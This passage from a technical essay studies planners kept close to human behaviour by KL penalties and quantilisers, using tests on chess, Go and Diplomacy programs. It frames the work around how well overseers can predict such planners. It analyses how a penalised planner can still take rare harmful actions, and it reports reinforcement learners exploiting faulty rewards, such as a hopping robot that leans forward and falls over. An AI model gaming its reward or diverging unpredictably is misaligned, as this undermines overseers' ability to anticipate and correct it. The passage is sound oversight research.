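| Planner, λ = 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.24 | 1.30 |
| Planner, λ = 0.05 | 0.87 | 1.41 | 2.28 |
| Pure maximiser | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A loss of 0.75 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 47% for the actual move. That probability falls to 27% at λ = 0.1 and to 5% for the pure maximiser. In this example, a heavier penalty makes the planner easier to forecast for someone who knows only what people do.

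In real chess, the loss on people's own moves is higher than in this example. Jacob and colleagues measured a log loss of 1.44 nats for Maia, a model that imitates human chess players, on the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999. This is equivalent to giving the actual move a probability of about 24%. Some of the loss is Maia's own error, so the players are somewhat less random than this figure implies. Still, an overseer who used Maia to predict a planner that matched these players exactly would have the same loss, and no value of λ would remove it.

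An overseer who also knows λ and the planner's values can do better by working out π and forecasting with it. The average loss is then H(π), which is lower by exactly the KL divergence. This overseer would do best with the pure maximiser, whose H(π) is zero. The penalty helps overseers who understand people better than they understand the planner, which may well be the usual case, but it doesn't make the planner more predictable to every overseer.

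By the same identity, subtracting λ times the KL divergence is equivalent to subtracting λ times the overseer's log loss and adding λ times the planner's own randomness. A designer who cared only about that overseer's loss could drop the randomness term. The planner would then always take the action with the highest Q(a) + λ ln τ(a). In the three-move example at λ = 0.1, it would play A every time, and the overseer's loss would be 0.36, half of what it is for people. But once λ fell below 0.076, it would play C every time, and the loss would jump to 3.00. The randomness term prevents this sudden switch by making the planner spread its choices.

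### What a KL limit allows for rare events

KL divergence is an average, and a small average leaves room for rare disasters. Suppose people take some harmful action with probability ε, and the planner's divergence from people is at most K. Lumping all the other actions together can't increase the divergence, so the planner's probability p of doing the harmful thing has to satisfy

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \;\le\; K$$

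If people take the harmful action with probability ε of one in a million and K is 1 nat, the policy can take it with probability p as high as 0.095, or 95,000 times as often. K allows this because the divergence weights the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 11.5, by the 9.5% of the time the policy takes the harmful action, and the policy can act exactly like a person the rest of the time.

The limit gets weaker over a long run, because the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A step can add 0.01 nats without anyone noticing. This is about the divergence when people choose evenly between two options and the planner chooses them 57% and 43% of the time. After 1,000 such steps, the total is 10 nats. An event with a one-in-a-million chance over the whole run under the human policy could then have a 76% chance under the planner.

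These are worst cases over every policy with a given divergence, and a penalised planner has no reason to choose the worst one. It multiplies an action's human probability only as far as its estimate of the action's value justifies. If all its estimates lie within a range D, no action can become more than e^(D/λ) times as likely as it is for people. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) proves this and uses the result to keep a small language model near its teacher. With D = 1 and λ = 0.1, the multiplier is at most about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million action stays below about 2%. At λ = 0.05 the limit is about 485 million, which is too high to constrain such an action.

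However, the multiplier grows exponentially with the size of the planner's mistake. If the three-move example also had a harmful fourth move that people play once in a million times, and λ stayed at 0.1, a planner that wrongly valued this move at 1.0 would play it 0.01% of the time. At a value of 1.5 it would play the move 1.5% of the time, and at 2.0, 69% of the time. So the penalty works well against small errors in the reward but fails against large ones, which an overseer would most like it to catch.

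Tree search protects less well against actions people rarely take, because its implicit penalty is KL(τ‖π), whereas piKL uses KL(π‖τ). Suppose people take one action almost always and another once in a million times, and the planner values them at 0 and 1 respectively. With λ = 0.1, the planner takes the rare action about 2% of the time under the piKL penalty, and 90% of the time under the exact solution for the tree-search penalty. The tree-search penalty does stop the planner from abandoning common actions, because no action's probability can fall below λ/(λ + D) of its human probability, where D is the gap between the highest and lowest action values. In this example, that fraction is about 9%.

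### Capping the ratio with a quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner that limits the multiplier directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea, which she published in 2016. A **quantiliser** ranks actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q of what people do, and picks from it at random, with each action weighted by how often people take it. At q = 0.1, this amounts to sampling many actions from the human policy, keeping the best tenth, and choosing one of those at random. At q = 1 the quantiliser imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser restricted to things people sometimes do.

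A quantiliser divides the human probability of each action above the cutoff by q and gives each action below it a probability of zero. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is for people, however wrong the reward is. In the example with the harmful fourth move, a quantiliser at q = 0.1 would play that move with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, whether the planner assigned it a value of 1.0 or a billion.

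The same cap applies to harm that the reward leaves out. If people's actions cause some average amount of this harm, a 0.1-quantiliser causes at most ten times that amount on average. The cap holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

A quantiliser's divergence from the human policy is at most ln(1/q), so we can compare the two kinds of limit at the same number of nats. The table shows the highest probability each limit allows for an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the human policy.

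| Limit on the divergence | KL limit alone | Quantiliser with that divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat (q = 0.37) | 0.095 | 0.0000027 |
| 2.3 nats (q = 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.00001 |
| 10 nats (q = 0.000045) | 0.76 | 0.022 |

The difference arises because a limit on average divergence lets the planner act normally almost everywhere and use its whole allowance on one strange action. A cap on the ratio applies to each action separately, so acting normally elsewhere doesn't let the planner diverge more on that one.

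Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other rule has a better guarantee of this kind. Any policy has an action whose probability it raises most relative to people, say by a factor of t. All the unrecorded harm could come from that action, in which case the policy would cause t times the small average harm that people cause. The guarantee therefore depends only on the policy's largest multiplier, and keeping the others lower doesn't improve it. A quantiliser gets the most reward possible under a given cap by raising the best actions all the way to the cap and dropping the rest.

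Carey also warns that methods that weigh reward against imitation can suffer unlimited losses. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains that such planners tend to settle on one action. Among continuous actions such as steering angles, any exact choice has a human probability of zero, so the multiplier has no limit. This is a fair objection to the planner without the randomness refund, which takes the single action with the best combined score. The solution of the piKL objective spreads its choices and keeps every multiplier below e^(D/λ), so the objection doesn't apply to it in the same way. But a program that computes that solution and then always plays its most likely action loses this bound.

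### What the cap costs

In the three-move example, the penalised planner at λ = 0.1 plays C five times as often as people do. A quantiliser with q = 0.2, which also plays no move more than five times as often as people do, plays C 25% of the time and B 75%. Its expected reward is 0.59, compared with 0.56 for the penalised planner, but its divergence from the human policy is larger, at 1.23. A penalised planner allowed that much divergence would have an expected reward of 0.63 and play C twelve times as often as people do. The quantiliser therefore gets more reward under a given cap on how many times more often than people it can play any move, while the KL-penalised planner gets more under a given limit on average divergence.

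The quantiliser also never plays A, the move people choose 70% of the time. An overseer forecasting with the human policy would have a log loss of 1.79 nats, compared with 1.30 for the penalised planner with the same cap. In this example, the quantiliser protects better against rare disasters but is harder to forecast.

The cap also limits brilliant actions as much as disastrous ones. If a person would play AlphaGo's move 37 once in 10,000 times, a 0.1-quantiliser would play it at most once in 1,000, however good it was. A KL planner could play it nearly every time if the move's advantage was large enough compared with λ.

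Repetition weakens the cap much as it weakens a KL limit. If a planner quantilises every step at q = 0.1, it could make a particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely as it is for people, so the cap would let it always follow a sequence that people follow one time in a million. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. A designer could keep the multiplier at ten over 1,000 steps by setting q to about 0.998, but this discards only the worst 0.2% of human actions at each step. The planner could instead rank whole plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once, but it would then need a model of complete human plans.

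### When the human record is good enough

The guarantee limits the AI's harm only relative to the harm people cause, so it is weak if they cause a lot. *When to use quantilization* argues that teachers may leave some failures out of the reward, but should not leave out those they often commit. Anything that matters must therefore be either in the reward or visible in the demonstrations.

Taylor's guarantee also assumes that unrecorded effects are never good. Suppose a courier firm's reward counts only delivery times, and some couriers are slow because they carry parcels upstairs for customers. A quantiliser that keeps the fastest tenth excludes them. The couriers' unrecorded effects may have looked harmless on average only because the helpful couriers made up for the reckless ones. Carey shows that if unrecorded benefits can be as large as c, the guarantee gets worse by c(1 − q)/q, which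 is nine times c at q = 0.1.

Carey proves that if harms are limited but benefits are not, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither is limited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. The essay puts fully general, autonomous tasks in the second case, since both their harms and their benefits can be very large. That would limit quantilisers to narrower tasks where doing modestly better than a person is enough.

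Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay upright and travel. The reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over, and the learners in the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball table, also exploited their rewards. The quantilisers avoided the worst of this exploitation in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, although Carey claims in the abstract that they outperform the baselines. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on the highest-scoring human runs. Such networks only approximate the policy that the theorem describes, so their multipliers can exceed 1/q.

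## Tests on recorded games and in matches: chess and Go

Chess and Go are convenient for measuring how closely a planner follows human play because websites and archives hold millions of human games. To measure human-likeness, researchers calculate move-matching accuracy on games kept out of the training data. To measure strength, they play the program against the plain imitation model, which uses the same network but doesn't search. If the program wins more than half the games, the search has made it stronger.

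### Adding search to Maia

Most of the chess experiments build on Maia, a set of nine imitation networks that McIlroy-Young and colleagues released in 2020. Each network learned from games on Lichess, a free chess website, by players in one 100-point rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Maia assigns a probability to each move in a position without searching ahead.

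Imitation works less well for stronger players. The weakest Maia networks play better than the people they imitate if they always choose the most likely move, because different players make different mistakes and averaging across players removes most of them. But as the players' rating rises, the networks improve much less than the players do. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the 1900 network is clearly weaker than the players it imitates except in the fastest games, where people have little time to calculate.

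Search can supply the missing calculation, but at first it seemed to make the program less human. In a second report from 2020, the Maia team added Monte Carlo tree search with a standard engine's settings, and the program became significantly worse at predicting people's moves.

Jacob and colleagues got the opposite result with different settings. They ran only 50 iterations per move, used Maia's probabilities as the prior, and varied c, the constant that controls how strongly the search favours moves with a high prior. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, c = 10 corresponds to a penalty weight of about 0.88, c = 2 to about 0.18, and c = 0.5 to about 0.04. For chess, they excluded the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. For Go, they trained their own imitation network on about 73,000 professional games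 from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016.

The table gives the percentage of human moves that each program ranked first.

| Players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
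| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

In every row, accuracy rises as c decreases from 10, peaks, and then falls below that of plain imitation. The program searches equally long at every setting, so the fall comes from weighting its value estimates too heavily relative to the human prior. The standard engine settings of 2020 probably had the same problem.

The best setting depends on the players' rating. For players rated 1100, search adds at most 0.2 percentage points, and at c = 2 and c = 1 it makes the network match them less closely. For players rated 1900, search adds 1.1 points at c = 2 and still helps at c = 1. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value, so a model of them needs more planning.

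This explanation is supported by tests of each Maia network on players from every rating band, in which search improved predictions most for players at or above the level the network had learned from. Search therefore seems to change a network's play in roughly the way people's play changes as they improve. This means no single value of λ is right for "human" play in general. A λ tuned on experts' games could make the program less like the novices who may have to supervise it.

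### Large gains in strength, small gains in accuracy

Even the largest gain in accuracy, 1.1 points for players rated 1900, means only one more matched move in about 90. To calculate log loss, Jacob and colleagues adjusted the search's visit shares with a method based on Grill and colleagues' exact solution, because a move that the search never tries has a share of zero, which would make the loss infinite if a person had played it. The loss for these players improved only slightly at c = 2, from 1.440 nats to 1.418, and worsened to 1.529 at c = 0.5. These three losses correspond to typical probabilities of 23.7%, 24.2% and 21.7% for the human's move.

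The gain in strength is much larger. For each setting, the searching program played 1,000 games against the same network without search, with both sides sampling moves from their policies. Most settings improved both accuracy and results. Some won more than 90% of games while matching more human moves than the network without search, and the paper summarises the win rate for chess and Go together as more than 85%. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, and 85% to about 300.

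Strength and human-likeness therefore both increase at first, while the human prior still has a lot of weight. At c = 0.5, the program matches human moves less accurately than plain imitation does for all four groups, so any strength it gains there comes with less human-like play.

Part of the high win rate probably comes from avoiding rare blunders rather than from looking ahead. An imitator that draws moves from its full policy will sometimes play a terrible move that people choose once in a hundred games. A search of 50 iterations rarely visits such a move, and it can't play a move it hasn't visited. Jacob and colleagues also played no games against humans, and a win rate against Maia doesn't directly measure strength against people. They infer that a well-tuned search could match 1900-rated players, who are stronger than Maia.

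The search also used Maia's value estimates, which come from the results of human games, so it favoured positions from which people tend to win. A program that used an engine's value estimates might have drifted away from human moves even at a higher penalty weight.

### Searching longer where people think longer

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested a searching program against people. Their program, Allie, treats a chess game much as a language model treats a text. It takes the two players' ratings, the time limits and the moves so far, and predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would think about it, and who will win. It learned from 91 million Lichess games of blitz, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. None of the training data came from a chess engine.

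Allie's number of search iterations is proportional to how long it predicts a person would think about the position, with an average of 50. A position with a predicted time of eight seconds gets four times as many iterations as one with a predicted time of two seconds. Predicted and actual thinking times have a correlation of 0.70, which is high enough for this approach to make sense.

The adaptive budget also changes the weight of the human prior. By Grill and colleagues' formula, raising the budget from 50 to 250 iterations, with the same c and 30 legal moves, cuts the implied penalty weight by about a third. Allie therefore relies least on human habit in the positions where people think hardest. This may match how people play, since they presumably calculate when habit isn't enough, but an overseer may also care most about those positions.

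On 884,049 positions from recorded games, Allie ranked the human's move first 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with it (each with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points). The researchers compared it with the Maia network closest to the players' rating, which scored 51.6%. Adaptive search improved Allie's accuracy only for games at ratings of 2300 and above, which fits the pattern Jacob and colleagues found with Maia.

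The researchers then put four versions of Allie and Maia on Lichess for several weeks, where the five programs played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The aim was to give every opponent an even match, so three versions of Allie played at their opponent's rating instead of as well as they could. Zhang and colleagues sorted the opponents into 200-point rating groups, estimated the rating at which each program had performed against each group, and took the difference between that rating and the group's average. The skill gap in the table is the average of these differences.

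| Program | Human moves matched | Average skill gap (Elo) | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 127 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 iterations every move | 55.9% | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 | 2528 |

An average gap of 49 Elo means the stronger side would score about 57%. The adaptive version of Allie had a gap of at most 95 Elo in any group. Without search, Allie was a fair match for players below 2100 but scored only 11% against those above 2400.

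The fourth version of Allie shows that randomness was not the main reason for this weakness. It always played the move it predicted a 2500-rated player would be most likely to make, and it never searched. It was far too strong for weak opponents, performing at 1799 against players rated 1100, but it performed at only 2260 against players rated 2500.

The table also shows that move matching reveals little about strength. Allie without search matched 4.1 percentage points more human moves than Maia, yet the two performed almost identically against the strongest players. The two versions of Allie with search had the same accuracy and the same average amount of search, but their performance against those players differed by 210 Elo. Most moves in a game are routine, and any good model of human play predicts many of them. Games between strong players are decided by a few difficult positions, which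 barely affect an average over 884,049 positions.

### Better imitation without search

By 2026, better imitation had improved accuracy more than search had. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a successor to Maia that ranks the human's move first 57.1% of the time on Allie's test positions, without any search. Maia-3 has fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters, the numbers that a network learns. A version with 5 million parameters, one-seventieth as many as Allie, reaches 55.4%.

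The improvement comes partly from how Maia-3 represents the board. It represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares affect each other in the current position. For example, two squares at opposite ends of a diagonal are closely related if one of them holds a bishop. Allie instead has to infer the position from the list of moves.

Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions as input, and Monroe and colleagues found that this history improved its predictions substantially. An ideal player needs only the current position and a few details such as castling rights, but people follow plans, and their earlier moves reveal what they are trying to do. An anchor given only the present situation can't account for a plan that a person would already be following, so it may penalise a planner for continuing an ordinary one.

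Maia-3 was 5.5 points more accurate than the original Maia on these positions. Search added at most 1.1 points to Maia and 0.2 to Allie in their own tests. Improving the human policy has therefore helped match human moves more than adding search to it. A network can apparently learn many of the moves that people find by calculation without doing the calculation itself.

That doesn't make search unnecessary for strength, as Allie's results against experts showed. *Chessformer* reports large gains in strength, but for a different network with the same design, trained on the games of the engine Leela Chess Zero rather than on people's games. That network made Leela more than 100 Elo stronger. This is good evidence for the design, but it doesn't show that Maia-3 plays well.

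### Using an engine to predict the best players

Maia-3 has little basis for distinguishing a 2700-rated player from one rated 3200, because all its training games above 2600 share one rating group, with no more data than any 100-point band below it. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tries to make up for this with an engine.

Matilda starts with a mid-sized Maia-3 network, which lists the 16 most likely human moves. Even for players rated above 3000, the list includes the move the human played 99.7% of the time. Stockfish then evaluates each of the 16 moves. A small additional network uses Maia-3's probabilities and Stockfish's evaluations to raise or lower each move's score. This network was trained on strong players' games, only to predict their moves. Before training, all its adjustments are zero, so Matilda begins as an exact copy of Maia-3.

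Matilda's calculation resembles that of a penalised planner, which in effect adds each move's value, divided by λ, to its human log-probability. Matilda adds a learned adjustment to the human log-probability instead. This lets it learn that strong players usually spot one kind of mistake and often miss another, whereas a planner with a fixed λ responds to a given difference in value in the same way everywhere. Matilda has no reward to maximise, however, and will predict a bad move if it calculates that a person is likely to play one.

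For blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut log loss by 18.5%. This is a much bigger improvement than Jacob and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues got from tree search, but these players are a small and unusual group.

The gain grows steeply with rating. In blitz and slower "rapid" games together, Matilda cut the log loss by about 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 22% for those above 3000. Between 2500 and 2800 the reduction was only about 0.5%. But in that range Carlson used Stockfish only on the rapid games, which were a small minority, so an engine might still help predict a 2600-rated blitz player. Below 2500 Matilda had no engine evaluations, and it performed almost exactly as well as Maia-3.

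To find out how much the engine contributed, Carlson trained two versions on the same smaller set of games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. Above 3000, log loss was about 10% lower than Maia-3's with the evaluations and only about 0.5% lower without them, so the engine accounted for nearly all the gain in this comparison. Replacing Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero, which searches very differently, gave similar results up to 3000 and somewhat smaller gains above it. The finished Matilda trained on many more elite games and has no engine-free counterpart, so Stockfish's share of its six-point gain is unknown.

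The gains are also concentrated in particular moves. Players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's top move among the 16 candidates about half the time. When they did so and Maia-3's top move was worse by at least a pawn's value, the engine evaluations cut the log loss by 41%. When the players chose a different move, the evaluations made the prediction about 4% worse. In effect, Matilda has learned to give the engine's top move more probability when predicting elite players, which improves its predictions on average.

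### How far to trust the Matilda result

*Matilda* is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and each of its models comes from a single training run. The top band contains 105 players, including some who contributed only rapid games. The ten most active players supplied 39% of the moves, but predictions improved for 91% of the players, so the gain doesn't depend on a few prolific accounts.

Cheating is a more serious concern. Many of the highest-rated accounts on Lichess are openly engines, and the site has marked others as cheats. These two groups made up between 76% and 98% of the raw data at ratings above 3000. Carlson removed both groups, but the remaining "verified" humans are just accounts that Lichess had not labelled or caught. An undetected cheat would look like a person who calculates extremely well, and Stockfish's evaluations would predict that account's moves very well. Carlson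 does not directly estimate how many such accounts remain.

Another gap is Matilda's playing strength. Carlson released it as an engine that can play complete games, but reports no matches against Maia-3 or people. Matilda may well play better than Maia-3 because it matches elite players' moves more often. But the two searching versions of Allie had identical accuracy and very different results, so only games between Matilda and Maia-3 can show which is stronger.

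A smaller experiment with Matilda has a more direct use for oversight. Carlson tested whether a simple formula could predict, before any search, which positions would benefit from searching. With half the computing budget, searching only where the formula recommended it captured 82% of the gain from searching everywhere, while spreading the same budget without regard to position captured 51%. The formula can therefore partly predict where searching will change the forecast of a strong player's move. If the same is true of planners, overseers might know when to expect a surprising move even if they can't predict the move itself.

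### KataGo's human network

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any person. Its creator, David Wu, also led the chess and Go experiments for Jacob and colleagues. In 2024 he added a network that imitates people by predicting what an amateur of a given rank or a professional from a given year would play. KataGo can combine this network with its usual search to play in a human style, so it is a working example of a superhuman planner with an adjustable human prior.

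Carlson measured the accuracy of the human network by itself, but did not test that combination. The network's top-ranked move matched the actual move 52.3% of the time for strong amateurs of 5 to 6 dan and 53.5% for those of 7 dan and above. For professionals, it matched 52.1% of the time in games from 2014 and 2015 and 55.5% in games from 2025. Jacob and colleagues reported 57.8% for their network, but they used different games, so the higher figure doesn't show that their network was the better imitator.

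The professional Go games provide a check on the chess result. Carlson built a Go version of Matilda that started from KataGo's human network and took its evaluations from a separate KataGo search. Including the evaluations cut the log loss by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for those in 2025. The earlier games came before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, when no program could have helped a professional to cheat and there were no superhuman moves to memorise. Strong players therefore find some of the moves that engines recommend by calculating for themselves. The effect is much smaller than in chess, although the Go models also had far less training data, so cheating may still explain part of the chess result.

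For amateurs, the evaluations made no measurable difference. This looks like the dependence on skill seen in chess, but the amateur and professional experiments also differed in method. The amateur experiment used one short search per position, which evaluated only about a third of the candidate moves, whereas the professional experiment evaluated every candidate separately.

The human network was more accurate on the later professional period than on the earlier one, possibly because today's professionals study with engines and so make the same choices more often. If so, some moves that would have looked strange in 2015 are now ordinary, and an anchor trained on recent games would penalise them less. What counts as "close to human" then depends on when the games were played, and an overseer who learned Go before AlphaGo may still find those moves strange.

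### Predicting people and predicting the program

None of these papers reports anyone trying to predict a program's moves. In move matching, the program predicts moves that a person has already made, whereas an overseer has to predict the program. A good score on one task doesn't guarantee a good score on the other, for the same reason that the two directions of the KL divergence can differ greatly.

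If h is the policy of the people in the recorded games and π is the program's, the program's average log loss on their moves is

$$-\sum_a h(a)\ln\pi(a) \;=\; H(h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\parallel\pi)$$

This measure contains KL(h‖π), the same direction of the divergence as the tree-search penalty, so moves that people almost never play hardly affect it. If an overseer forecasts with the human policy, their log loss contains the other direction, KL(π‖h), which is very sensitive to those moves.

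Suppose a program copies people perfectly 90% of the time and otherwise plays a move that a person would play once in 10,000 games. Suppose also that the entropy of people's own moves is 1.40 nats, close to the log loss that models achieve in chess.

| | Perfect copy of people | Copy with 10% strange moves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human moves | unchanged | unchanged |
| Program's log loss on human moves | 1.40 | 1.51 |
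| Overseer's log loss on the program's moves | 1.40 | 2.18 |

Accuracy doesn't change as long as people choose their favourite move more than about 11% of the time, because that move is still the program's most likely one. The usual log loss rises slightly. But one move in ten now completely surprises the overseer. The programs in these experiments probably don't behave like this, since short searches rarely visit moves with a very low prior, but the published accuracy figures can't rule it out. To rule it out, researchers would have to score the program's moves under the human policy. This is the same calculation in the other direction and requires no new games.

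Even that would measure surprise for an imaginary overseer who knows the human policy exactly. A real overseer knows some people's habits better than others. Few club players could say what someone rated 3000 would do in a difficult position, and even Maia-3 predicted such players well only with the help of Stockfish.

Differences between individual players make prediction slightly harder. Carlson gave Matilda a short numerical description of each player's style, learned from their earlier games. This cut Matilda's log loss by 1.4% for players rated between 1000 and 1250 and by 0.3% for those just below 2500, perhaps because weaker players have more moves that seem reasonable to them. An overseer who expects the program to play as they would therefore starts with a less accurate forecast than one who knows how the whole group plays, and the difference is likely to be largest among beginners.

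The comments of Allie's opponents come closest to evidence from people watching such a program. Many wrote that it played like a human, and one contrasted its reasonable mistakes with the absurd ones of a weakened Stockfish. But they all knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their judgement. Players also repeatedly complained that Allie blundered late in the game, although its accuracy at predicting human moves rises towards the end. Both could be true, since people also blunder late in blitz games. If so, the players mistook human-like behaviour for a defect in the program.

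## Trials with partners and live opponents: Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving

A chess program can learn to beat people without any information about how they play. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears when players can gain by cooperating, and that unlimited computing power would not restore it. In such games, a program has to act in ways its partners expect.

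### Conventions that only copies share

In a simple coordination game, two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver keeps left or right, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they crash. Two copies of a program that train together may settle on keeping left. They score 1 every time with each other but 0 with people who keep right. Training doesn't reveal this problem, because both conventions earn the same reward.

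A KL penalty can break the tie. If people keep right 99% of the time, a program that always keeps right has a divergence of 0.01 from the human policy, and one that always keeps left has a divergence of 4.6. While the copies still choose at random, neither side earns more, so even a tiny penalty moves them towards keeping right, at no loss of reward.

A tiny penalty can't get copies that already keep left to switch, though, because a copy that switched alone would crash. Under the penalised planner's formula, keeping left remains stable in this example unless λ is above about 0.12. The proof that a penalised game has a single equilibrium covers only two-player games with opposed interests, so in a cooperative game the result can still depend on where training starts.

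### Diplomacy against other programs

In Diplomacy, each of the seven players starts with three or four supply centres and the same number of units, and wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 centres. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's. Only one player can win, but players rarely do well without help. Players of the no-press version can't talk, so they signal with their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit. If nobody wins, the players usually split one point in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. The average score is therefore one seventh, or 14.3%.

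Jacob and colleagues built piKL-HedgeBot, which uses piKL-hedge to look one turn ahead. They measured its accuracy on 226 human games and its strength in 700 games per setting, each against six copies of the imitation network. At λ = 0.1 it matched human orders about as often as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001 it beat searches without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy.

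In this test, a small penalty for departing from human play made the program stronger as well as more human-like. Without the penalty, the program searches for an equilibrium in which all seven players ignore human habits, and then picks orders that suit those imagined players rather than its actual opponents.

The test favours the method, however, because the six opponents were copies of the network used as the anchor. Jacob and colleagues also ran games with all seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs. In these games, piKL-HedgeBot averaged 32.9% at λ = 0.001, and RMBot, which used the same networks but searched without a penalty, averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Search clearly helped, because the imitation network averaged only 7.9%.

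### Planning for players of different strengths

Some players are careful and others careless, so a single λ can't represent how differently they weigh habit against reward. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the single λ with a probability distribution over several values, and called the new algorithm DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". In every iteration of the search, the algorithm draws a λ for each player and uses it to compute that player's policy.

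For example, if the human policy rates two orders as equally likely but one is worth 0.1 less, a simulated player with λ = 0.01 chooses the worse order about once in 22,000 turns, while one with λ = 0.1 chooses it 27% of the time. In a population split evenly between λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, players choose the worse order about 7% of the time. The planner can therefore allow for blunders without treating every player as likely to make them.

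Bakhtin and colleagues used those four values for the simulated players on every turn after the first, while the program chose its orders with λ = 0.0001. They reasoned that a good partner should respond well to human behaviour, which is different from copying it. The simulated opponents still treated the program as an ordinary member of the population. On the opening turn, the researchers raised all the values, using 0.01 for the program, so that its openings would be varied and closer to human ones.

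At that weight, an advantage of 0.1% of the total score multiplies an order's odds by about 22,000, so the penalty hardly constrains the program's own choice. Any resemblance to human play must come largely from its networks, which propose the orders and evaluate positions.

Those networks are trained through self-play with the same search. On each turn of a training game, the policy network proposes orders for every player, and DiL-piKL computes an equilibrium among them. The value network learns to predict the result of playing that equilibrium, and the policy network learns to propose the orders that the equilibrium favours. The value network thus learns what a position is worth when competent, fairly human-like players play on from it. A value network trained on the imitator's games would undervalue a position that only accurate defence can hold, because the imitator would make mistakes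 and lose it.

This procedure produced two versions of a program called Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. In a pool of other programs, their average scores were 29% and 28%, and the next best program scored 20%. But six of the eight baseline programs in that pool used DiL-piKL or a best response to the imitation policy, so Diplodocus played opponents much like those assumed in its training.

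### A tournament with people

The stronger test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one program, all anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one. They earned an hourly wage, which removed a motive for colluding.

Two other programs took part. DORA trained through self-play, without human data. BRBot trained to do as well as it could against the imitation policy, with no penalty on its own actions. Each of the four programs played 50 games.

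| Program | Average score (± standard error) | Elo rank among the 43 who played at least 5 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The Elo ranking adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the country each player was assigned. People took second, fourth and fifth place. Two people had higher average scores than Diplodocus, but they played only three games between them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

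DORA scored 14 points less than Diplodocus-High, a gap almost three times its standard error, so programs with human data probably have an advantage. BRBot scored only 4 points less than Diplodocus-High, a gap smaller than its standard error, and it used human data only to model other people, not to restrain its own play. The tournament is therefore good evidence that modelling people helps a program, but much weaker evidence that acting like them does.

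Three expert players also each read seven games by each of the four programs, without knowing which program was which, and judged how human-like they were. Two named Diplodocus-High as the most human-like, and one of them called it "a boring human, but a human nonetheless". The third chose Diplodocus-Low but said that some of its plays were stronger than a person's and not what you would expect from one.

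One of the experts rated the quality of Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional" and another rated it "very weak", apparently because no two experts read the same games. The expert who admired it also found it "quite predictable" in what made it change alliances, and thought an opponent might exploit that. The expert formed this impression from finished games, so we don't know how well they would have forecast the next move.

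### Cicero and the question of honesty

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) introduced Cicero, a program from Meta that combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning.

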